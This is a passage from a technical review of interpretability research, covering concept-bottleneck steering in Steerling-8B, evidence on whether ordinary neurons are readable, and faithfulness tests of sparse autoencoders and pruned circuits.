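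Known concept alignment is more informative. Mistral rates how well the tokens that a concept's vector favours most match the concept's name. The average rating of 3.77 lies between "partially represent the concept" and "mostly represent the concept". Pretraining never directly rewarded this match, so it is some evidence that the vectors acquired the intended meanings. The independence loss rose by 85 percent in the instruction-tuned model, which means that the known and unknown channels overlapped more in the version people would talk to.

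Barbiero and colleagues, one of whom (Barbiero) had commented on a draft of Guide Labs' paper, ran their own test on Steerling-8B. They identified which small changes to the model's internal representation alter its output, then checked whether the same changes alter its most active known concepts. About 500 concepts, or 1.5 percent of the list, accounted for nearly all the output's sensitivity. But they left the unknown concepts out of the calculation, so the test doesn't show how much those matter. Five hundred concepts are also far more than a person can check for each prediction, and the model predicted text less well when the group kept only the 16 most active.

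### Steering with a concept's own vector

The model already uses a vector for each concept, so steering doesn't require a search for a direction. Guide Labs adds the concept's vector to the activations at each position still to be filled in, at a chosen layer and every later one. It sets the strength separately for each concept so that the largest direct effect on any token's score is the same for every concept.

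Suppressing a concept takes more than subtracting its vector, because subtraction also raises the score of every token whose vector points the opposite way. For a concept about academic and commercial publishing, subtraction promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". The team therefore lowers the scores of only the tokens that the concept promotes, and also pushes the activations away from the concept.

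To test steering, the team generated texts for 72 random concepts and used Mistral to rate each text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and how well it read. The harmonic mean in the last column is low if either score is low.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
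| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-trained, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering the pretrained model lowered the quality of its text, and about a third of the concepts never became active at any strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the model never having been trained with injected vectors. They added four short phases with injected vectors during mid-training. One loss trained the module to detect the injected concept, and another trained the model to use words typical of it. In a controlled trial with 10 billion tokens of training, these phases raised the harmonic mean from 1.088 to 1.189 and left benchmark scores nearly unchanged.

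Even so, steering the mid-trained model worked only about as well as describing the concept in the pretrained model's prompt. Steering expressed the concept more strongly, but prompting produced much better text. That is a modest result for a model built around its concepts, though prompting can't target the unknown concepts because they have no descriptions to put in a prompt.

Steering also lacks the predictability of the exact split, because the injected vector passes through several ordinary transformer layers before it reaches the module, and the table of contributions can't be used to predict how those layers will change it.

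### What the module can't explain

The biggest gap is that the module describes only the output of the last of Steerling's 32 ordinary layers. If the model solves an arithmetic problem, the module might show that "arithmetic" contributed to the answer, but not which steps produced the answer. Guide Labs acknowledges this limit and says its guarantee covers particular questions about an output, not every neuron or attention head.

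The library also limits what the module can name, because its concepts are chosen in advance. These concepts mostly describe what a passage is about, and 38 percent of them are scientific because the training data contains a lot of science. A property that doesn't show in the text, such as whether a writer believes their own claim, is unlikely to get a label, however important it is to the model's behaviour. Anything outside the library has to go through the unknown channel or the residual. The unknown concepts outnumber the known ones three to one, and people have to interpret them afterwards, as with SAE latents. Madsen and colleagues call the fixed library a first attempt and hope that later libraries will grow and let users add to them.

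Building labelled concepts into a model may make it less capable. Steerling-8B scores below most open models of its size, although those models used more training compute.

### A small comparison under equal conditions

Guide Labs' results come from one large model that nobody else is likely to retrain, but Barbiero and colleagues compared several designs at a tiny scale. They trained an ordinary language model and four models with concept bottlenecks on simple children's stories, using the same four-layer transformer for all five. They took 623 concepts from the stories, following the Atlas method. One of the four bottleneck models had a plain bottleneck, another added an unrestricted residual, and a third imitated Steerling.

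In the fourth, their own design, the part that predicts from concepts trains on its own loss, unaffected by the residual. The residual then learns to correct that part's predictions but passes no gradients back to it. Switching off the residual therefore leaves exactly the model that training on concepts alone would have produced. A further loss term encourages the full model to respond to a change in a concept in the same way as the concept-only part.

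The plain bottleneck had a perplexity more than ten times that of the ordinary model, so even 623 concepts leave out a lot of the information in very simple text. The three models with a side channel closed most of the gap, and Barbiero's design had the lowest perplexity of the four. All four recognized concepts accurately in new text. But the models with side channels had 43 to 132 percent more parameters than the ordinary model, which gave them some advantage in the comparison.

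The designs differed more in how much the concepts still controlled the output. With the unrestricted residual, changing a concept had only about a third of the effect it had in the plain bottleneck. Barbiero's design had about twice that effect. The imitation of Steerling had the weakest average effect, but its steering went through the early transformer layers, while the other designs changed the concepts directly. In a second test of the Steerling imitation, suppressing a group of concepts made the related words almost disappear, and promoting the group made them about as common as in the plain bottleneck.

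Barbiero's group conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design", but their results support a weaker claim. When they switched off the residual, which has no labels, their best model's perplexity rose to about that of the plain bottleneck, so most of the model's fluency came from the residual.

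## The view that ordinary neurons are already readable

SAEs, weight-sparse transformers and concept bottlenecks are responses to the belief that an ordinary model's neurons mix unrelated things. If that belief is mostly wrong, researchers don't need any of them. The model already computes its neurons' values, so nobody has to train a second network or accept errors in its reconstructions. Developers can also keep whatever architecture performs best. Someone still has to work out what the neurons mean, and the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million, but an SAE's latents need descriptions too.

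### Why an early vision model looked tangled

InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, contributed a lot to the belief that neurons aren't a natural unit for people to study. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and Anthropic (2023) cited that neuron when arguing for this belief. Cammarata, who helped produce some of the early evidence, now thinks the field misinterpreted that evidence.

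Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news article about the essay, explains how the method of interpreting neurons changed. Researchers used to generate an artificial image that activated a neuron as strongly as possible. Because the training set contained many cats and dogs, this search often added whiskers and fur that had little to do with the neuron. Cammarata's team instead made the search follow the path by which real images activate the neuron, and also looked at what makes its activation most negative. They found that the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes, including foxes' pointed faces, flames and jets of water from fireboats. Round things such as balls and wheels make its activation more negative.

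The second famous example was a circuit in which a car signal seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah found it in 2019 and thought the network was storing the signal there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers it. The "dog" neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, which helps the network recognize both dogs and cars. To Cammarata's knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

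InceptionV1's later layers really were messy, so better tools explain only part of the improvement in readability. Cammarata blames the architecture for overloading those layers. Newer designs such as ConvNeXt include changes that help deep layers learn, and the same changes made neurons easier to read. With the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of last-layer neurons became easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

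Superposition predicts that a network short of neurons will combine unrelated features. Cammarata trained improved versions of the model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones instead responded to broader features. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a large one has separate neurons for different kinds. Cammarata also cut one of InceptionV1's layers from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. According to Leiphone, all ten neurons were still readable, and one responded to curves and rings that ten separate detectors had handled before. But the theory predicts the most superposition among rarely active features, which were the ones that shared directions in the toy models, and curves appear in almost every photograph.

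### One main job per pole

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect further, related patterns during training. One language model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last patterns would call the neuron polysemantic.

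A long enough chain of associations can connect almost any two things, so a plausible story told afterwards is weak evidence that a connection is real. Following the neuron through training, as Cammarata did, provides better evidence, but it doesn't show which of the neuron's triggers is present in a given text.

From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The two studies used different models, tools and units, so the increase can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

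The 90 percent figure also depends on how many weak activations the count includes. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Tool errors can also lower the figure. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's seemingly unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at earlier text. Cammarata treats the estimate as a rough guide and cares more about why things share a neuron than about the exact percentage.

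The poles matter because most recent language models use gated neurons, usually of a type called SwiGLU. Here the first of the two weighted sums, the "gate", passes through a function called SiLU before it multiplies the second, the "up" value:

- value = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)
- SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. With a gate of 2 and an up value of 3, the neuron's value is about 5.3. If the up value is −3, the result is −5.3. If the gate is −4, an up value of 3 gives only −0.2. When the gate is large and positive, the neuron can therefore take large values of either sign, and the sign determines whether it adds its fixed output vector to the residual stream or subtracts it. Positive and negative values can occur on different inputs and have opposite effects, so it makes sense to describe them separately.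 Treating each sign as its own unit also doubles the number of units, which makes it easier for each to have a single function.

In the chess models that Yang's group compared, single neurons in the gated model detected board properties less well than those in the ordinary GELU model. This earlier result fits poorly with the claim that newer architectures have cleaner neurons, although a test that doesn't separate the poles could underrate gated neurons.

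### Goodfire's tests on a mixture-of-experts model

Cammarata's essay is informal, but a companion study from Goodfire provides more systematic evidence. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with gated neurons. They first tested how many neurons matter. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's selected experts and set the other 92.2 percent to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent.

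For a model with a loss of 2 nats, that would be an increase of 0.058 nats with every layer modified at once. Many SAEs raise the loss by more than that at a single layer. However, this method uses 320 neurons per layer, three to six times as many as the 50 or 100 latents that Alibaba's SAEs use per token. An average loss can also hide serious damage on a few inputs, as it did in Goodfire's own experiments with 8-bit training.

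The result is evidence against the idea that most computation is spread over thousands of weak activations. It is little evidence of how many meanings a neuron has. A polysemantic neuron could easily pass this test, because a given token usually involves only one of the neuron's meanings.

To count each neuron's meanings, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons caused it to activate on a particular text and which later neurons used its output. They grouped similar subcircuits of this kind into "modes", so two texts on different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron has the same function in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The team accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but says that these have only a few modes, which its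 methods can identify.

AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. The team tested these descriptions in several ways:

- A judge model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95 percent of the time.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's activations token by token. When the neuron was strongly active, the simulation repaired 73 percent of the restorable damage from switching it off.
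- A model used the description to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The last test is the most impressive, because a description that only summarized known examples would be less likely to produce stronger ones. The 95 percent accuracy is less informative than it looks, because random text is easy to distinguish from text that activates the neuron. Suppose 300 passages out of 10,000 activate a neuron, and the judge is right 95 percent of the time on both those passages and the rest. The judge would correctly flag 285 passages and wrongly flag 485. The simulation also leaves more than a quarter of the restorable damage unrepaired, and these errors could build up when simulating hundreds of neurons together.

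Agents can find patterns in almost anything, so a neuron's description is also more meaningful if it fits the neuron better than a description written for an arbitrary direction fits that direction. Goodfire's analysis of modes therefore includes random directions as baselines. The 95 and 73 percent figures are for neurons alone, so they don't measure any advantage over other directions.

### Circuits made of neurons

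If neurons are good units, researchers should also be able to explain a behaviour with a small number of them. Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The parents", the model should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 sentence pairs to choose a circuit and 40 other pairs to evaluate it.

They score a circuit by fixing every neuron outside it at its average value and measuring how strongly the model still prefers the correct verb:

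- faithfulness = (circuit − none) / (full model − none)

Each term is the average gap between the scores of the correct and incorrect verbs, and "none" is the gap with every neuron fixed at its average. If the gap is 4.0 in the full model, 0.5 with no neurons and 3.65 with the circuit, faithfulness is (3.65 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.9. They also fix only the circuit's neurons at their averages, which should remove the preference for the correct verb if the circuit is complete.

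Earlier comparisons had found neurons much worse than SAE latents. One reason, according to Arora's group, is that those comparisons used the entries of the MLP's output vector rather than the neurons' activations. The output vector is added to the residual stream, where individual entries have no special meaning. Using the activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

Second, the usual method of estimating each neuron's contribution is noisy. It moves a neuron in steps from its value on one version of a sentence to its value on another and averages the gradient, which took ten backward passes in this study. Arora and his co-authors used RelP, which needs only one backward pass. RelP treats part of each nonlinear function as a constant. When the gate's input is 2, for example, SiLU multiplies it by 0.88, and RelP keeps that 0.88 fixed when it calculates gradients. Where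 a neuron multiplies two sums, RelP halves the gradient through each one so that it doesn't count the product twice. These changes affect only the choice of neurons, and the final scores come from the original model.

With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the neuron circuits were as small as those made of SAE latents. Tests on Gemma 2 2B and 9B supported the same conclusion. Smaller circuits had been one reason to train SAEs on MLPs, and these results weaken it. Both kinds of circuit may still be hard to read. When Arora's group tested the connections between neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80 percent faithfulness. OpenAI's circuit for closing strings has nine edges, but it comes from a far smaller model.

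The group then traced how the chat version of Llama answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The circuit for this question had 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the "state" group didn't affect the top answer, but changing each of the other five had effects that matched its label. Anthropic had found similar steps in a different model using cross-layer transcoders, which have to be trained.

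Across 50 questions of this kind, changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. The neuron's automatic description, that it responds to "is" in sentences about state capitals, doesn't include this effect. The explanation of the Texas example also covers only the 23 readable neurons in the circuit and leaves out the other 234. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they have since built an automated system to group and describe them.

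### What a neuron adds to the output

Many neurons may be easier to understand from their outputs than from their inputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic Fellows report, describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that activates for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". An automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name.

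Shone and Dunlap read a neuron's output vector with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates directions inside a model into words. For each layer, the J-lens averages, across many positions in many texts, how small changes at that layer affect later computation, to produce one linear map. The translation can be unreliable. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that some positions contribute very noisy gradients to the average, and they describe a newer version that finds intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

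Shone and Dunlap use the lens to answer three objections to studying neurons:

- Neurons respond to unrelated inputs, but they contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases sampled.
- Representations seem to change between layers, but a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when the researchers moved it to most other layers.
- Facts are spread over many neurons, and it usually takes changes to many of them to make the model get a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to that fact.

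The 1 percent figure counts only unrelated concepts that a neuron adds at the same time, and doesn't show whether the neuron has one meaning. A neuron always writes along the same line, so its output can't vary nearly as much as its inputs. The output matters for explaining why the model wrote "John", but this neuron's activity alone doesn't help someone tell whether a user is asking about password cracking.

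The practical results in the second part of the report fit this pattern. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons could steer a model about as well as trained methods. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden in a model.

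### How many neurons a prediction needs

Goodfire's sparsity figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with up to 35 billion parameters, measuring how many neurons each must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the larger models had so many more neurons in total that the number needed per token still rose.

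| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Nobody can read 286,000 neurons to understand one token, even if each has a clear description. The number is so much larger than Arora's 200 because these neurons preserve everything that affects the prediction, while Arora's circuits preserve only a preference between two verbs. Researchers can still get short answers to narrow questions, but a full account of a prediction seems to get longer as models grow.

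inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire had left one expert in each layer untouched, a shared one that processes every token. Counting its neurons raises the share that Goodfire kept from 7.8 to about 18 percent. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12 percent were enough for the same loss. This is still sparse, and sparser than in any of the Gemma 3 models.

The router may explain some of why neurons look clean in mixture-of-experts models. An expert's neurons look unusually selective on the tokens that the router sends them. In two models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Goodfire studied a different model, in which routing depends much less on the token itself. Cammarata reports roughly similar results for dense and mixture-of-experts models, which suggests that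 the router isn't the whole explanation.

The choice of text could matter as much as the choice of model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people want interpretability mainly for surprising behaviour, and asks for tests on nonsense text, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Explanations should also tell a reader more about what the model will do than the prompt itself does. The Texas circuit arguably passes this test, because it shows an intermediate step that appears in neither the question nor the answer. A neuron that responds to Colorado in a passage about Colorado tells the reader no more than the passage does.

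### What neurons leave out

Even a perfect description of every neuron would cover only the MLPs. In Arora's circuits, the attention heads keep working normally, and RelP treats the weight each head gives to each token as fixed. The method can therefore show what information came from "Dallas" but not why a head attended to it. Much of the explanation in OpenAI's circuits for closing strings and brackets concerned why heads attended to particular tokens.

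Neuron descriptions are also less precise for weak activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect in the top and bottom 3 percent of their range, which is where their descriptions are most precise. Any effects of interference weights would be easier to miss in weak activations, where Cammarata also finds more offshoots. Removing weak activations does limited harm on average, but a safety monitor might need to detect a concept that is only weakly active.

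The residual stream is a bigger problem for the view because it has no neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that typical transformers store extra features in nearly perpendicular directions in the stream, but not in their MLP neurons. The stream has far fewer dimensions, so it needs compression much more. Superposition in the neurons would also create too much interference, and Linsefors thinks correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile.

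Linsefors also cites VPD, a Goodfire method that breaks a model's weights into components. VPD found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons. If MLPs performed many more separate computations than they have neurons, one might expect VPD to find more components than neurons, although it could have missed some.

InceptionV1 is only part of the case for superposition, which also rests on the toy networks, the softmax linear units and the dense layer that Korznikov's group trained to imitate a sparse one. These other results show that networks can use superposition and sometimes benefit from it, but not how much of it there is in the MLPs of a large language model.

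Models might also store more facts than they have neurons without mixing unrelated concepts in the same neuron. If recalling a fact takes a combination of neurons with related meanings, as Shone and Dunlap found, each neuron can help recall many facts. A few thousand neurons can form far more combinations than a model has facts to store.

If Linsefors is right, SAEs have little left to untangle in MLPs but more in the residual stream. Most public SAE collections cover the residual stream, where an SAE can describe everything that earlier layers have passed on at one position, including what attention brought from other tokens. The neurons that wrote this information might be spread across dozens of layers and many earlier tokens.

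## Whether the features and circuits reflect what the model computes

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model computes. The three views first disagree about faithfulness, which matters because an SAE that takes little compute to train, or a tiny circuit, is of little use if it describes a different computation that happens to give the same output. Someone who relied on it might predict the model's behavior correctly on familiar text and wrongly on new text. Critics of SAEs argue that the latents may come from the SAE's training and not from the model. Circuits in weight-sparse models and in ordinary neurons need the same faithfulness checks as SAEs, and some of the weight-sparse circuits have failed them.

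### SAEs with random parts

Benchmark scores are good evidence for an SAE only if an SAE that has learned little scores badly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with three handicapped SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, each with 73,728 latents:

- The frozen decoder keeps every latent's direction at its random starting value.
- The frozen encoder keeps the random weights that determine which texts activate each latent, so training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.
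- The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but it must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

The soft-frozen SAE performed close to a fully trained one. It scored 0.87 on automated interpretability (the trained SAE scored 0.90), 0.69 on finding a concept with a single latent (0.72), and 0.73 on editing one fact without disturbing others (0.72). It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the trained SAE.

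This is weaker evidence against SAEs than it seems, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 still lets a feature's direction turn 37 degrees. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream, the nearest of 73,728 uniformly random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with any given feature, and a 37-degree turn can raise that to about 0.67. The soft-frozen SAE could therefore learn a good deal. The two fully frozen versions did clearly worse, with an explained variance of about 0.6 and similar scores for editing facts. But in one comparison the frozen decoder found concepts as well as the trained SAE did, so a good score on that benchmark is weak evidence that an SAE has learned the right directions.

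In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model instead. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. In the larger models, the latents scored about as well on automated interpretability as latents from the trained model. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each token received a new random vector every time it appeared. Text has regularities, and a random network may preserve enough of them in its activations for an SAE to find.

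The scores missed a difference between the random and trained models. Latents from the random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens, at every depth. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if training had created more abstract features. An average score can hide this difference, just as averages hid the damage that low-precision training did on rare inputs.

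Artificial data allow a more direct check because researchers choose the features themselves. Korznikov's group generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9 percent of them, while BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 but still explained about two-thirds of the variance. With uneven frequencies, which are more realistic, TopK found 43 percent and the other three designs found 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common features. The group calls this a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

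The outcome also depends heavily on the artificial data. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tried 16 settings. Existing SAEs generally did well when dictionaries were small and frequencies were fairly even, but got much worse as either condition changed. It is unclear which setting most resembles a language model.

### Whether a second training run finds the same latents

If an SAE finds the model's own features, two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights should learn the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, showed that they often don't. The overlap between runs was 30 percent for Llama 3 8B and 42 percent for smaller SAEs trained on Pythia 160M. Paulo and Belrose also compared one Pythia SAE with eight others, and about 35 percent of its latents had no counterpart in any of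 them. Many of the unmatched latents had good descriptions, so a single run probably misses features that another would find.

Longer training increased the overlap and larger dictionaries reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up activation space but not a complete list of the features a model uses.

The latents that do reappear seem to be the important ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent of one SAE had a close match in the other 95. On average, a latent had a match in about 75 percent of them, but many reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones, so the researchers switched off four times as many of them for a fair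 comparison. This still harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than switching off stable ones. The unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial things such as punctuation and word fragments.

Different runs appeared to describe the same region of activation space with different directions, so the unstable latents weren't simply noise. In a plane, for example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can describe any point, but so can (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), and the data may favour neither pair. In GPT-2, the unstable latents occupied a region whose effective dimension was about 60 percent of the whole space's. Agreement between runs on such a large region is much weaker evidence than agreement on individual features.

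*Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends reporting stability between seeds alongside reconstruction error. Training extra SAEs to measure stability would use up much of the compute that the more efficient designs save. For TopK SAEs, Lim, Dasari and Flint (2026) found in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* that six statistics from a single run predict stability well and take little compute. The best predictor of the six is crowding. Latents with many close neighbours in the dictionary are more likely to reappear in other runs than isolated ones. This could partly be an effect of how researchers count matches, since a latent in a crowded region has more chances to be close to a latent in another dictionary.

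Choi's group instead tries to make the runs agree. An ordinary encoder chooses the latents in a single pass, and its choices are often worse than the dictionary allows. Updating the dictionary on the basis of poor choices may send different runs in different directions. Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder:

1. For each activation, it searches for a few latents and values that reconstruct it well, improving the answer over 30 rounds while the dictionary stays fixed.
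2. It recalculates the values of the chosen latents to undo the L1 penalty's shrinkage.
3. It updates the dictionary to reduce the error, with an extra penalty when two latents that are active together point in nearly the same direction.

On two vision and two language models, matched latents from different ConSDL runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.84. That is 17.6 percent higher than the average of six existing designs, but only 1.9 percent higher than the best of them. ConSDL made a larger difference to the correlation between runs of the latents' values, which was 13.3 percent higher than with the best alternative.

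Training a ConSDL dictionary of 12,288 latents on Pythia 160M takes about 1.4 billion FLOPs per token, 12 times as many as training a TopK SAE. Encoding text with the finished dictionary takes about 69 times as many as with a TopK SAE, because every token needs its own search. For the same training compute, researchers could train a dozen TopK SAEs and keep the latents that reappear. Gerasimov's group used a similar method, pooling latents from several runs and building a new SAE from the most reproducible ones. After brief tuning, the new SAE lost almost no explained variance. Choi's comparison doesn't include this alternative, and it covers only small models.

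Different runs could agree on latents that are wrong. On Choi's artificial data, at least, the methods whose runs agreed most were also the ones that recovered most of the true features.

### The case that larger SAEs converge

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the most optimistic account of this variation. They assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of "atomic" features, only a few of which are active at once. They prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE too small to hold every atomic feature will still recover the most common ones.

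Their analogy is a person who has to describe daily life with a small vocabulary and often sees a tree beside a pavement. Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" work better than a single word for the pair, even in a small vocabulary. The single word seems efficient, but describing a tree alone would take that word plus another for "no pavement".

The theory predicts that larger SAEs keep the features of smaller ones, though many researchers expected otherwise because broad latents often split into narrower ones as dictionaries grow. Peng's group tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70 percent of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in every larger one. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 percent of their directions. Principal component analysis, a standard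 method that doesn't look for sparse features, gave almost no overlap in most cases.

Some broad features, such as one for words that begin with "a", faded in medium-sized SAEs but came back in the largest. When the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest, these features no longer faded, so the splitting may come mainly from limiting active latents too strictly.

These findings are consistent with the instability between seeds, because the common features can be stable while most of a large dictionary is not. Seventy percent of 4,096 latents is about 2,900, or 2 percent of the largest dictionary. The proof also guarantees little about rare features. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of features certain to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size, though simulated SAEs recovered far more. A stable feature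 also isn't necessarily one that the model uses. It might be a regularity in the text that passes through the model without affecting its output, like those Heap's group found in random networks.

### Circuits that pruning creates

These doubts also apply to weight-sparse transformers, even though their units are part of the model itself. Their circuits come from a pruning search, and Drori found in a February 2026 replication that the search can produce circuits the full model doesn't use.

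OpenAI's pruning fixes every node outside the circuit at its average value, a method called mean ablation. This removes the node's information about the particular input but keeps its usual level, which later layers may depend on. A node that varies between 4 and 6 and averages 5, for example, is held at 5. Zero ablation would set it to 0, a value later layers might never normally receive. If the circuit still performs the task, researchers take this as evidence that it contains the parts that matter for the task.

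Drori first pruned a model to do a nonsensical task. The model normally predicts "she" after a phrase such as "when Rita left", and "he" if the name is a man's. The nonsensical task required "when" after women's names and "is" after men's. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with more than 95 percent accuracy. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so the nonsensical behaviour was harder to produce. Even so, pruning had created a behaviour that the original model lacked.

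Circuits for real tasks could be misleading too. One attention head attends strongly to the person's name in the full model but equally to every token in the pruned circuit. Equal attention works only because the remaining values are large at names and close to zero elsewhere. Another node distinguishes questions from statements in the pruned circuit but not in the full model.

The most practical test used new prompts. In "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the model should continue with "him", meaning Leo. Drori pruned the model only on sentences about a man and a woman, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of these produced circuits that used only the second rule, which fails when both people have the same gender. The full model got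 81 percent of those same-gender sentences right, so it can't have depended on that rule.

Part of the cause is a normalization step that rescales the residual stream before the output. Removing nodes shrinks the stream, so the step magnifies what is left, and a few small contributions can determine the prediction. Keeping the full model's scale made the circuits much larger. On the same-gender sentences, this change improved the larger model's circuits but made the smaller model's worse.

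The evidence for OpenAI's circuits is stronger than the evidence for Drori's. Drori's models had only two layers, and Drori switched to zero ablation early because it gave smaller circuits. Drori later wrote that mean ablation might have been more faithful, at about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. OpenAI used mean ablation throughout. Its researchers also showed that removing a circuit's nodes from the intact model ruined the behaviour, and they used the bracket circuit to correctly predict mistakes by the full model. Drori criticises the pruning method but doesn't settle whether sparse weights themselves help.

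### Stricter ways to remove the rest of the model

A researcher who works on breaking models' weights into components described the same problem in reply to Drori. With enough nodes to choose from, a search can remove important ones whose effects happen to cancel. The researcher suggested removing random selections of the nodes outside the circuit, or selections an adversary picks to do the most damage. A circuit that depends on such a cancellation will then fail. The adversary has to use one selection for a whole batch of texts, since otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise.

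The same researcher suspected that recent work on neuron circuits might have this problem, but hadn't checked. Arora's circuits do use mean ablation, but Arora's group ranked neurons by their estimated contribution instead of searching for the set that gave the best result, which leaves less room for cancellation. Drori expects circuits chosen this way to be more faithful.

Causal scrubbing tests the meaning of the nodes as well. It replaces each node's activation with one from a different text, chosen so that the swap should barely change the model's predictions if the explanation is right. If a node supposedly carries only the gender of the first name, researchers can replace its activation on a sentence about Leo with its activation on a sentence about Samuel. Nodes outside the circuit can take their activations from any sentence. Each replacement is an activation that the model really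 produces, unlike an average. Drori thinks the idea is on the right track but possibly too strict, because any detail missing from the explanation can count against it, even a harmless one such as the length of the sentence.

### A fair control for pruned networks

Researchers usually fine-tune a pruned model to restore its accuracy, so differences between it and the original dense model may come from fine-tuning rather than pruning. To account for this, *Sparse but Not Simpler* fine-tuned an unpruned copy of its vision transformer in the same way.

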